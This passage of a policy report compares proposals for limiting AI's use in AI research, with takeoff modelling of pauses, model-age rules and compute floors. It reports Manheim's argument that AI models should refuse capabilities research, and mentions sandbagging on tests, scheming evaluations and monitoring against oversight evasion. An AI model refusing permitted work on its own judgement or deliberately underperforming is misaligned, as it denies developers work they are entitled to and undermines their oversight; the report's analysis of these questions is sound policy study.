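In the online discussion of the scenario, one critic objected that limits on large data centres would not stop researchers from finding an algorithm that needs very little hardware, and that publishing everything would then help it spread. The critic wanted secrecy, with security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for passing on advanced results. A defender of Plan A replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. The critic's objection is weaker if most important improvements need enormous training runs, because publishing them is then less dangerous.

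The AI Futures Project suggests a temporary pause that a single country could adopt with almost no preparation. Companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers or leave it idle, so their products would stay available but training would stop. The pause would still have gaps, because a company could generate training data before it began, and staff could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

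### Keeping AI out of the research

Other prohibitions apply only to AI's part in the research. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together scientists from China and the West, proposed a red line. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) restates it as a rule that no AI system should improve itself or another AI system without explicit human approval and participation.

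This red line would rule out full automation but allow training, products and most of today's internal use to continue. Anthropic's index found no area of its research in August 2026 where AI worked without any human involvement. Clymer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. Until somebody does, a company could let agents do nearly everything and still comply if a person approved each project and helped a little.

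*A Narrow Path* (2024), a stricter plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would prohibit AI systems from improving AI systems, as part of a wider effort to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Large training runs would need a licence. The AI Futures Project also mentions a total ban on AI help with AI research as the extreme version of its own proposals. People could still train and sell new models under such a ban, but at Anthropic, where AI writes more than 80 per cent of the code, they would have to write that code themselves.

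Manheim, in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, argues that AI systems should refuse any research that is not clearly for safety. A model that helps build its replacement has little reason to expect the replacement to share its goals. Such a refusal would need no law or treaty, and people could still do the research themselves.

Manheim doubts that refusal by AI models would work with current systems, which have little autonomy. If a model refused, its developer could retrain it until it complied. A commenter on his post added that refusals would probably achieve little if the models were too weak to do research alone. Another suggested that an irresponsible developer could use existing methods for controlling untrusted AI to stop a model from secretly doing poor work. Anthropic's measures in Claude Fable 5 show that a developer can make a model less helpful with frontier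 research, but Anthropic chose to apply them to outsiders. Refusal therefore seems unlikely to restrict internal use unless the developer wants it to.

### Letting only older or weaker models help

The AI Futures Project's model-age rule would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least a set number of months earlier, perhaps nine. Today, if a company finishes a model in January, its researchers can start using it immediately. Under a nine-month rule, they would have to keep using last year's models until October, even if the company finished newer models in May and September. The company could still sell each model as soon as it was ready, so customers would get it before the company's own researchers could use it for AI research.

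Anthropic's new 14-day wait and the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed as a legal requirement are much shorter versions of this rule. A two-week wait leaves time for tests but barely changes which model the researchers use. With a nine-month wait, they would often be using a model a generation or more behind the newest one.

A variant would replace the age limit with a capability cap, such as a maximum score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The cap could rise over time. A fixed cap would end the feedback loop once research tools reached it, whereas the age limit only lengthens each cycle. The AI Futures Project thinks a fixed cap would be feasible for one country acting alone only if it was fairly high.

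The age rule is simpler to apply because the date a model finished training is easier to establish than its ability. A developer could evade a cap on ability by making a model deliberately underperform on tests, though the project expects auditors to detect this. Both versions would require auditors to inspect a model's work and decide whether it counts as AI research. The project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too easy to evade. It calls all its national proposals tentative and says it has studied limits on research use less deeply than its other recommendations.

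Howard's rule is narrower still, because it would bar only the leading laboratory from using its top model for frontier research. In the thread that Willison reproduces, Howard says the rule would also avoid "a dangerous power imbalance", since competitors would have access to the best model. He does not want a slowdown himself, and would rather let as many people as possible use AI to improve AI.

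Under Howard's rule, companies could continue to train and sell models, and the leader would have to share its best one. But if the ranking covers only released models, a company could keep a stronger one to itself and use it freely. To prevent this, somebody would have to test the companies' internal models too.

### Reserving compute for customers and safety

Compute floors limit AI research by requiring developers to spend most of their compute on something else. The AI Futures Project suggests at least 70 per cent for serving outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that the company publishes. That leaves at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gave a looser example of 80 per cent for customers and 20 per cent for AI research.

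The floors also restrict training, because the 5 per cent has to cover final training runs, experiments and the models that assist researchers. Suppose a developer with 100 units of compute uses 34 for customers and 66 for research. The 34 is roughly the highest customer share that Anthropic's filing suggests for early 2026. If a tenth of the 66 goes to final training runs, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, those runs take 6.6 units. Under the floors the developer would have only 5 units for all three uses, too few to repeat those runs even if it ran none of the experiments that make a new model better.

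The restriction would allow more capability work as the developer grew. If its total compute tripled, the 5 per cent allowed for this work would equal 15 per cent of its original compute. But each extra unit of compute for capability work would require 14 more for customers and 5 more for safety. The amount of research a company could do would therefore depend on how well its products sold, and a company with too few customers would have to cut its prices or leave chips idle.

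Developers could also try to use the customers' share for research. For example, an outside company might buy access to a model, use it to produce training data and sell that data to the developer. The AI Futures Project would therefore make developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from customers. This would remove one of the main ways that public products improve later models.

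The publication requirement is meant to discourage companies from counting capability research as safety research. Regulators would struggle to tell the two apart, because much of the work serves both purposes and the company knows far more about it than they do. If the results have to be public, a company that uses the safety share to improve its models pays for all of the work but shares the benefit with its competitors.

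Too much openness could make the safety work less useful, since companies would not want to run experiments on secret production code that they then had to publish. The project would start with a safety share of about 5 per cent, allow auditors to approve exceptions, and raise the share to 25 per cent once the system worked. A company could also meet the requirement by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

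Auditors with the same access as a senior employee would check where the compute went. The government would track the models' capabilities and adjust the percentages if progress was too fast or too slow. The project recommends choosing either compute floors or the model-age rule, but would allow combining the age rule with the safety share.

The group's members are confident that strict limits would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate coding, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to start sooner, but all support trying out moderate limits now, especially a safety share of 5 to 20 per cent.

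### Limits that wait for a threshold

Many people who worry about automated research do not want to limit it yet. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support international work on the technology and governance that would make it possible to pace "the frontier of automated AI development". The letter came out in late July 2026. Zvi counted 1,224 signatures a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and the total later passed 1,300.

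The letter gives three main reasons. The companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, nobody can predict how much this will speed up progress, and competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The letter does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Fortune (2026) found its wording careful and slightly vague. Such wording probably helped the letter attract support from company leaders. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

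The letter does not define "pace", so people who agree with it can want very different things. The AI Futures Project takes pacing to mean controlling when AI above a given level of ability arrives. The Institute for Progress thinks a paced version of automated research could still improve AI much faster than it improves today.

The Institute for Progress proposes that analysts first identify which kinds of automated research are likely to create severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute to other work. The developer could use them to spread existing AI through the economy, for instance by serving customers or building new applications. It could also use them to make further automation safer, either by improving the models or by preparing society for their effects.

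The institute would move resources to nearly the same uses as the compute floors would, but only after a threshold is reached, and only away from the most dangerous work. Training and products could otherwise continue. The institute doesn't specify where the thresholds should be, which makes its plan easier to support but harder to evaluate.

For now the institute recommends 23 preparatory measures, none of which limits developers' internal use of AI for research. They include public reporting on research automation, at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a data centre where outsiders can verify every use of the chips, and joint guidelines with China. The institute wants near-term policies to be worth having even if automated research turns out to be harmless. It also fears that without preparation, a frightening incident would lead to crude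 measures such as a ban on new data centres.

In Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), Davidson proposes numerical limits for companies to adopt as their own policy. He considers AI very dangerous once it could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. For example, if the compute needed to train a given model used to halve every 12 months, it would then halve every 4 months, falling to an eighth in a year.

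The company should act before that point, so the warning sign is a doubling of the pace of progress. Three years' worth of progress in 18 months would count if AI was a plausible cause, and one year's worth in six months would count if AI was very likely the cause. To catch a sudden jump, the company would also test whether each new model could do many research tasks by itself.

After either warning, the company would pause development unless it had strong protections, including security that can keep out a hostile state, monitoring that can stop a misaligned model from corrupting its successors, and an outside organisation that must approve high-stakes decisions. The company would also set itself a speed limit, which it could exceed to avoid falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. That exception is understandable, but in a close race each company may believe it applies.

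Anthropic may already have passed the warning sign. METR's findings imply that AI has made the company's algorithmic progress about 2 to 2.5 times as fast, though a figure as low as about 1.5 is also plausible. METR also used 2024–25 as its baseline, not 2020–23.

Clymer and colleagues ask for less. After a two-day workshop with 20 participants, they proposed four minimum safeguards. Before AI agents do most of a company's research and engineering, its staff should:

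- thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how the company trains and tests its models, even where AI does that work
- be able to detect agents that seriously misuse compute, for instance by starting a training run without permission.

Before AI can rapidly improve itself to catastrophic capabilities with little human help, the company should:

- quickly tell its government about any catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research
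- have security good enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing its critical software.

By their definition, agents do most of the work once losing them would hurt a laboratory's productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. The thresholds only indicate when the safeguards should be ready, so nothing has to stop at that point. But the first safeguard could slow research if companies took it seriously, since people would have to keep up with what the agents were doing. It also partly defines the human approval that the Beijing statement left undefined.

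### Permission that depends on risk

A government could also cap the risk each company poses and let companies decide how to stay under the cap. The AI Futures Project regards this as the best system in principle and the hardest to run. Several independent groups with employee-level access would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe over a coming period. A company could do as much automated research as it liked while the weighted average of its estimates stayed below a legal maximum.

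The project gives a risk limit of 1 per cent a month as an example. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the combined risk would be about 42 per cent. The project defends a limit this high by supposing that an unrestricted takeoff would carry a 75 per cent risk, and that a country that slowed down much further might lose its lead.

A company could lower its assessed risk by using a safer but less efficient model, or by withdrawing a model that tried to influence its successor. Neither step would count in its favour under compute floors. However, the risk estimates would depend heavily on judgement. Companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use high estimates to punish a company it disliked.

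Stix and colleagues propose that companies approve a model for internal use only after testing it for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of its own goals. A dedicated board would supervise internal deployment, staff would get different levels of access according to need, and the government would receive information about the model's abilities and safeguards. These rules would limit who uses a model and how, but companies could continue training models and offering products.

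Other industries already need official permission before a product reaches the market. Under American rules, a company that wants to test a new chemical on a limited group of customers must first show the Environmental Protection Agency that the chemical will not present an unreasonable risk. The company must then keep to the quantity and number of people it declared. A comparable permit for an AI model might limit the number of copies or the kinds of research they could do. An AI permit would need frequent review because a model, unlike most chemicals, can help its maker invent the next one.

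### What the law already covers

Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and thought that in most of them, "deploy" could include internal use. Several federal bills define a deployer as someone who operates an AI system "for internal use" or for others, while Colorado's AI act of 2024 defines deploying a high-risk system as using it.

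These definitions are less useful for slowing takeoff than they sound, because many of the texts never became law and the duties they impose often concern other dangers. For example, a Washington State bill might have covered a tool that assigns tasks to a company's research engineers, but the bill's purpose was to protect them from discrimination. Stix and colleagues themselves do not advocate stretching existing laws to cover internal deployment.

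The argument that the EU's AI Act covers internal use rests on the phrase "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system for one's own use in the Union. That could cover an AI research assistant used in Paris, but not one used only in San Francisco. The Act's provisions on general-purpose models apply when a provider places a model on the European market. One of its recitals excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that sells a powerful model in Europe must assess and reduce its systemic risks, but that duty may never apply to a model that only the developer's own researchers use.

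California's SB 53, passed in 2025, deals with internal use more directly. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, but sets separate duties for internal use. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, builds on California's approach and relies on published safety plans and prompt reports of serious incidents. Neither law limits how much AI research a developer may have its models do.

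In an open letter of September 2026 published by the New York State Assembly (2026), sponsors of state frontier AI laws called on AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. The sponsors expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, and they left the framework's terms to the companies.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Use of AI for AI research | Frontier training | Products |
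|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Banned where it advances towards superintelligence | Stops | Existing models could probably continue |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | No rapid acceleration, and all research is public | Continues slowly, with pauses | Continue |
| Temporary pause (AI Futures Project) | Stops | Stops | Continue |
| *A Narrow Path* | Banned | Needs a licence | Continue within limits |
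| Beijing red line | Needs human approval and assistance | Continues | Continue |
| Refusal by models (Manheim) | Models decline it | Continues with human labour | Continue |
| Model-age rule (AI Futures Project) | Only models about nine months old or older | Continues | Continue |
| Capability cap (AI Futures Project) | Only models below a set level | Continues | Continue |
| Howard's rule | The leader may not use its top model | Continues | Continue, and the leader must share its best model |
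| Compute floors (AI Futures Project) | Shares 5% of compute with training and experiments | Shrinks sharply at first | Continue, with at least 70% of compute |
| Risk threshold (AI Futures Project) | Free while the assessed risk is low enough | Same condition | Same condition |
| Company threshold (Forethought) | Pauses after a warning sign unless protections are ready | Same condition | Not specified |
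| If-then plan (Institute for Progress) | Incentives to do less of the riskiest work past a threshold | Mostly continues | Encouraged |
| Internal approval (Stix and colleagues) | Needs safety tests and controlled access | Continues | Continue |
| Minimum safeguards (Clymer and colleagues) | Free, with oversight, disclosure and security | Continues | Continue |

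## How far would a limit slow takeoff if training and products continued?

If the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, banning the use of AI in AI research would probably slow AI progress by 20 to 60 per cent compared with unrestricted use. Larger training runs and more human researchers would still improve models at roughly the pace of 2024. If the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, a ban could prevent a very fast takeoff. Milder limits would do less, and developers could recover much of the lost progress within a year or so of a limit ending.

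### What a limit leaves in place

A complete ban on internal research use removes the AI labour that writes experiment code, fixes errors and watches training runs. It leaves four other sources of progress:

- Human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at frontier companies have grown two- to threefold a year.
- Experiment compute, which could grow faster than before if developers gave it the chips that used to run AI researchers.
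- Larger training runs.
- Ideas that a developer already has but has not used.

If algorithmic efficiency and training compute keep growing at their past rates, their product, effective compute, will grow 13.5-fold a year. A year of that growth corresponds to about 17 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8.

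Compute may not keep growing this fast. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time needed to bring new compute into use. OpenAI's stock of compute has been growing about 2.2-fold a year. Training runs can grow faster than the stock for a while, because they started as a small part of it. But if they start at 10 per cent of the stock and grow fivefold a year, they will use all of it in under three years. A ban on AI researchers would free some chips and let a developer keep up that growth a little longer.

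### The long-run effect of a full ban

Cunningham and colleagues do not calculate how much a ban would slow progress, but the answer follows from their equations. It depends on the loop gain, or how much of each efficiency gain returns through better AI researchers. Suppose that training compute is fixed and a developer adds staff and research chips at a steady rate. Efficiency eventually settles into steady growth, which has two parts:

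growth in efficiency = growth from added staff and chips + loop gain × growth in efficiency

Solving for growth in efficiency gives:

growth in efficiency = growth from added staff and chips / (1 − loop gain)

A full ban on using its own AI for research sets the loop gain to zero, so the developer keeps only the growth from added staff and chips. Without a ban, the estimate that each index point adds 9 per cent to research implies a loop gain of 0.585, which makes efficiency grow 2.4 times as fast. If people would need a year to triple efficiency without AI, they would need five months with it.

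| Loop gain | Pace compared with a full ban | Loss from a full ban | Loss from halving the loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times | 20% | 11% |
| 0.39 | 1.6 times | 39% | 24% |
| 0.585 | 2.4 times | 59% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 5 times | 80% | 67% |

These percentages for overall progress stay the same if training compute grows, because larger runs also produce better AI researchers. But a ban on using AI for research doesn't affect the direct benefit of larger runs, so with training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, effective compute still grows 13.5-fold a year. If the developer instead froze the size of its training runs and kept a loop gain of 0.585, effective compute would grow about 14-fold a year. On these assumptions, the ban slows progress about as much as freezing training compute does.

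As a rough check, the 1.7-fold speed-up that METR's findings imply for Anthropic would correspond to a loop gain of about 0.4 if growth had already settled into a steady pace. It probably has not, and some of the speed-up may be a one-time benefit of giving agents to the whole staff, which would make the true loop gain lower. But Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger. As the loop gain approaches 1, the formula gives ever larger multipliers, and at 1 or above there is no steady pace to compare with the pace under a ban.

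Progress could be much slower in the first months of a ban than the ban's long-run effect suggests. Suppose AI has multiplied research effort by four and progress is running at 2.4 times the pace that people could sustain alone. If doubling effort doubles the speed of improvement, a ban immediately cuts progress to a quarter of its speed, or 0.6 times the pace people could sustain alone. It falls below that pace because the staff would be working without AI on the harder problems that AI had helped them reach. As the developer hired people and added chips, progress would recover to about 0.8 times that pace after a year and eventually match it.

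That recovery assumes that staff and experiment compute both keep tripling each year. Five years of tripling would multiply staff by 243, which is hard to imagine. If staff grew only 50% a year and salaries made up a third of research spending, algorithmic efficiency would grow about 2.4-fold a year instead of threefold. Developers may therefore need AI labour just to maintain the current pace. The Institute for Progress likewise considers it possible that fully automated research will only continue the existing trend. In that case, a ban would slow AI progress below today's pace even if no explosion had been coming.

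A ban could also matter more than the table suggests, because sales feed back into AI progress. A research loop of 0.585 and the generous estimate of 0.7 for the economic loops add up to more than 1, which is enough to sustain acceleration. A ban would remove the research loop and leave at most 0.7, though the difference would matter more over several years than over the first few months.

Even weak feedback can have a large effect on distant milestones. In Burtsev's scenario where feedback stays below the threshold, feedback brings human-level AI forward by only 2.7 years but superintelligence by 22 years. These illustrative figures differ because small gains keep accumulating. A ban might therefore seem to achieve little at first even if it would greatly delay superintelligence.

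### Less AI help or older AI help

Limits short of a ban can work in two main ways. In Burtsev's terms, a cap on internal research use lowers closure, the fraction of a model's potential help that reaches the next model. A model-age rule lets nearly all of that help through but lengthens the delay before an improvement speeds up research. Burtsev does not analyse either kind of limit himself.

Suppose the potential gain is 3, hardening (how quickly further improvements get harder) is 2 and closure is 0.8. The reproduction number is then 0.8 × 3 / 2, or 1.2, so each small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. If a cap reduces closure to 0.6, the number falls to 0.9 and improvements shrink from cycle to cycle. A modest cap can therefore end self-sustaining acceleration when the reproduction number is just above 1.

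A cap on compute might not reduce closure much, since researchers would give up their least useful AI work first. Keeping AI out of whole stages of research would reduce closure more reliably, if people couldn't do those stages as fast as AI.

A nine-month model-age rule affects a weak loop differently. Some progress comes straight from people and chips, so the rule doesn't delay it. Some depends on one earlier generation of AI researchers and arrives nine months late, some depends on two and arrives 18 months late, and so on. In the steady state, the average delay is:

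average delay = nine months × loop gain / (1 − loop gain)

By Cunningham and colleagues' equations, the rule would delay progress by about two months with a loop gain of 0.2, about six months at 0.39 and about 13 months at 0.585. Progress would slow while the delay built up, then return to its former pace. A full ban at 0.585 would instead reduce the pace by 59 per cent for as long as the ban lasted.

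Above the threshold, a longer delay slows the acceleration itself. In Burtsev's model, when research is very fast, a small improvement grows at a rate of:

growth rate = ln(reproduction number) / delay

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the rate is about 0.81 a year, so the improvement doubles in about ten months. Adding nine months to the delay reduces the rate to about 0.32 a year and increases the doubling time to about 26 months. The process still accelerates, because the reproduction number is still 1.5.

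The rule has less effect when research is slower. The table below shows solutions to Burtsev's full equation for three research speeds, measured by how quickly progress uses up the easier improvements. At a rate of 1 a year, the productivity of human research falls by about 63 per cent over a year unless AI makes up for it.

| Rate at which research uses up easier improvements | Growth rate with a six-month delay | Growth rate with a 15-month delay | Reduction |
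|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | 0.29 | 0.19 | 36% |
| 5 a year | 0.59 | 0.28 | 52% |
| No upper limit | 0.81 | 0.32 | 60% |

All these figures assume that the rule really adds nine months. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's proposal objected that the end of training is hard to define. If small updates don't restart the nine-month delay, a developer could keep improving an old model and use each update immediately. If every update restarts it, even a minor correction could make a useful model unavailable for nine months.

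### The AI Futures Project's simulations

The AI Futures Project used its own takeoff model to simulate both compute floors and a nine-month model-age rule, with either Kokotajlo's or Lifland's median values. Once AI can fully automate coding, the floors leave the company only 5 per cent of its compute for making models more capable. The project also assumed that the required safety research improves capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute would.

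Compared with the floors, the age rule allows faster progress at low levels of capability and slower progress at high levels. When models improve slowly, a nine-month-old model is almost as useful as a new one. When they improve quickly, it's far behind. In AI 2027, for example, AI multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by 3 in January 2027 and by 50 in September. Nine months earlier, the multipliers were about 1.5 and 2. Switching to models of that age would halve the pace in January but reduce it by 96 per cent in September. (Under a rule already in force, the September model would not have existed yet.)

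The project concludes that the age rule has its largest effect where takeoff would otherwise be fast. This agrees with the arithmetic from Burtsev's model, though both calculations assume that better models make better researchers. The project also suggests that people who doubt fast takeoff may accept the rule, since they would expect to lose little by it. That seems right for a company whose models improve slowly, but the company would still have to pay for audits and separate systems for its research staff.

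The floors gain most of their time while capabilities are relatively low. The project considers this a disadvantage because it thinks time is more valuable late in takeoff. It makes the same criticism of the age rule, and thinks well-run limits based on assessed risk would slow the late stages better than either.

According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By this rough rule of thumb, if the floors reduced the compute that improves capabilities from 66 per cent of a company's total to 10 per cent, counting the benefit from safety research, progress would slow to about 27 per cent of its former speed.

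In an example from the AI Futures Project, an unrestricted takeoff might take 18 months to go from automated coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At 27 per cent of the speed, this stage would take about five and a half years if compute stayed constant. If the company's compute grew 2.2-fold a year with or without the floors, it would take a little over three years. The floors would therefore roughly double the length of this stage, but their effect would weaken as 5 per cent amounted to more chips. The government would have to keep raising the floors to hold the pace steady.

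The effect also depends on when the limit starts. A limit that starts before AI can automate coding delays that milestone, but lengthens the later takeoff by less than a limit that starts afterward. Waiting saves the restriction for the stage that may be more dangerous, though the government might act too late. One commenter on the proposal estimated that an American law would take four to six years to become an enforceable rule. The project's members expect AI to automate coding between 2027 and 2030, so such a rule might miss the start of takeoff. Another commenter replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Even if Congress passed a law quickly, auditors would still have to be recruited and given access.

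### What happens when the limit ends

Progress could be unusually fast after a limit ends, because a limit that lets training and products continue also lets unused research capacity build up. The AI Futures Project calls this "dry tinder". It can take several forms:

- Chips that served customers or sat idle, which the developer could move to research. OpenAI has already shown that it can move large numbers of chips between uses within a week.
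- Models that the developer trained and sold but could not use for research.
- Ideas that human researchers had no time to test, and methods that a rule had banned.
- Training data that the developer generated before the rule began, in the case of a complete pause on training.

Cunningham and colleagues' equations imply that the developer eventually catches up completely. A limit leaves easier improvements in algorithmic efficiency still to be found, so research progresses unusually fast once effort returns to its old level. With training compute fixed, outside inputs tripling each year and speed proportional to effort, the developer would recover about two thirds of a small loss within a year. Growing training compute would speed up the recovery. A temporary limit may provide valuable time, but it does little to lower the level of AI that developers eventually reach.

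Takeoff could be more abrupt after a limit ends, because developers would have more compute by then. Suppose an unrestricted takeoff would last a year, and a two-year ban on using AIs as researchers starts just before it. A developer whose compute grows 2.2-fold a year would have 4.8 times as much when the ban ended. By the rule of thumb about compute, takeoff would then be about three times as fast and last about four months. It would finish about 28 months after the ban began, rather than 12 months, but people would have much less time to respond once it started.

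Longer limits could make the recovery far more abrupt. Forethought applies the same rule of thumb to AI 2040's Plan A, which restricts software progress from about 2030 while compute keeps growing. By 2033 there is about 100 times as much compute, so an intelligence explosion would be about 25 times as fast, and one that would have taken a year would take a couple of weeks. By 2040 compute has grown about 100-fold again, and the explosion would be about 600 times as fast, taking less than a day. These figures apply an uncertain rule across a huge range and leave out steps that extra chips can't shorten.

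More companies and countries would also own enough chips to start an intelligence explosion. Each might fear that another would secretly break the agreement, and be tempted to act first. Plan A proposes to deter this through mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within reach of China, and China would put its data centres in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working without regular permission from the other, and either country could destroy the other's data centres if it detected cheating.

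Forethought doubts that the countries would carry out this threat. They would have to detect a violation and respond before the explosion finished, perhaps within days. They would also have to accept enormous losses, because preventing rapid rebuilding requires destroying chip factories and much of the robotic industry as well as data centres. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which gives a country a reason not to attack first, this plan requires each country to be willing to attack even though it will lose its own data centres too. These problems seem serious for an agreement lasting ten years. The AI Futures Project thinks the mechanism matters less for a national limit, which might last only about a year before China caught up.

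Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, at least at first: stopping hardware growth while letting software improve slowly. This would leave fewer chips for a sudden explosion, and governments could still allow more hardware later, which would be much easier than destroying data centres already built. But secret projects could steal better software more easily than large numbers of chips. A limit on AI researchers that lets compute grow carries the opposite risks, so it is safer as a short measure than as a permanent one.

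Ending a limit gradually would reduce the jump. A regulator could shorten a nine-month wait to six months, then three, and check each time how much progress had accelerated. It could lower compute floors in the same way. Gradual steps would not help if one company or country suddenly broke the limit.

### If compute is the bottleneck

Most of these estimates assume that more AI labour produces more research. If a shortage of chips already limits experiments, improving the AI researchers raises research effort by less. The loop gain is then lower, so a ban or a model-age rule slows progress less. Compute floors still slow research substantially because they also restrict experiments and training.

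Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms are useful only if there is enough training compute to use them. With A for algorithmic efficiency and T for training compute, capability is:

C = min(A, T) × T

The first factor is whichever of A and T is smaller. Suppose A is 4 and T is 2. Capability is 2 × 2, or 4, and doubling A doesn't change it. Doubling T raises capability to 16, because the larger training run can also use better algorithms that the smaller one couldn't. If this formula were accurate, a developer with many unused algorithms could lose all its AI researchers and still progress quickly by building larger models. The loss would slow progress only once training compute had caught up with the algorithms.

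That extreme case may not last. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found methods for large models because they expected to build them. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems might look for methods that improve small models. They would have less reason to look for these methods under a limit that lets training grow.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give compute a larger role. They study the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. In their forecasting model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. They found a roughly linear relationship between the logarithms of training compute and time horizon in two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. This supports the claim that larger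 training runs help directly, but it doesn't test what happens when AI takes over the research. If their forecasting model is right, a limit that leaves compute growing would do little to slow progress, while building data centres more slowly would do a lot.

A compute bottleneck could also make the end of a long limit more dangerous. If chips are too scarce today for a software explosion, an unrestricted takeoff would be gradual. But if compute grew for years while AI was kept out of research, there might be enough chips for a fast takeoff when the limit ended. Forethought warns that a long agreement could create an explosion that would not otherwise have happened. This danger depends on developers saving their chips for later. If they use them for larger experiments during the limit, they will find some of the easier improvements and have less left to gain when AI returns to research.

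## Which uses of AI would count as AI research?

A limit on internal use of AI for research that leaves training unrestricted must distinguish AI research from training, and none of the proposals does so precisely. Developers now use AI in training to write the data, set the practice tasks and grade the answers. Counting all of this as AI research would stop most modern training, but exempting it all would let developers keep much of the feedback loop running.

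### Where the hard cases lie

The AI Futures Project words its model-age rule broadly. Under the rule, AI research could be "conducted or assisted" only by models that finished training at least nine months earlier. "Assisted" could cover anything from an agent that runs experiments to a tool that completes a line of code.

ControlAI's proposed ban on AI improving AI, set out in *A Narrow Path*, has a similar problem. In an online discussion of the plan, one reader called the ban too costly. The plan's writers answered that it covers only "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation, and not software that people write. The reader replied that this still seemed to include nearly all useful AI, such as ChatGPT. The reader is right, since every language model gets its weights from optimisation. The plan allows trivial help, such as fixing typos, and bans AI only from a major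 role. But many programmers let an assistant draft a whole function and then edit it, and somebody would have to decide whether that role is major.

MIRI's draft treaty instead restricts work by people or AI systems to improve the methods for creating frontier models (Article VIII). Under Article II, these methods include network designs, training algorithms and ways of generating data, but not techniques that leave a trained model's weights unchanged, such as better prompts. An international agency would rule on doubtful cases and could change the definitions.

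The table applies four of the proposals to the main hard cases. Their texts leave many of these open, so several entries are interpretations.

| Use of AI | Model-age rule, read strictly | Compute floors | MIRI's draft treaty | Beijing red line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing training data, grading answers or building practice tasks | Only older models | Uses up the 5% for capability work | Restricts new methods, and limits training separately | A person must approve and help |
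| Coding assistant for training software | Only older models | Uses up the 5% | Restricts the work if it improves the method | A person must approve and help |
| Making inference cheaper | Probably only older models | Experiments use up the 5% | Restricts changes to how developers make models | Unclear |
| Product engineering that also helps researchers | Unclear | Uses up the 5%, since it does not serve customers | Free if it leaves the weights alone | Unclear |
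| Testing, monitoring and safety research | Ideally exempt | Counts towards the 25% if published | Free unless it improves capability or efficiency | Free unless it improves a model |

It is hard to say whether using AI to make inference more efficient counts as AI research, because a model that needs half as much compute to run is no more capable. But the same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers or produce twice as much training data. If inference efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, after a year 5 per cent of a developer's compute can do as much inference as 12.5 per cent could before.

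Product engineering can help researchers indirectly. A company that sells a coding agent keeps improving the software that lets the model search files, run tests and recover from errors. Researchers could get more out of a nine-month-old model by running it in this software. If the product team built the software with the newest model, then the newest model has helped AI research. To prevent this, a regulator would have to keep the newest model out of much of the company's ordinary engineering.

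### A training run with an AI grader

Suppose a developer finishes model A in January and starts training model B in June. The training uses reinforcement learning on a million practice tasks, such as drafting a contract or finding the mistake in a report. B writes eight answers to each task, and A scores all eight million answers. The training software then adjusts B's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

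On a strict reading of the nine-month rule, A is assisting AI research, because its scores determine what B learns. A is only five months old, so the run is illegal. The developer could replace A with a grader that it finished by the previous September, but B would still break the rule, because B writes the answers it learns from and has not finished training. The strict reading would therefore prohibit the run even if a simple program did the grading. It would end all reinforcement learning, which defeats the aim of letting training continue.

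On a loose reading, everything inside the run counts as training, so A may grade B's work. The developer could also have A choose which tasks B should practise, write new ones where B fails, and revise the scoring guide when B finds ways to cheat. Researchers and engineers used to do these jobs. An engineer working at Mechanize's rate of a week per practice environment would have needed about 20 years to make the thousand that one employee made with AI tools, though those may have been simpler than Mechanize's.

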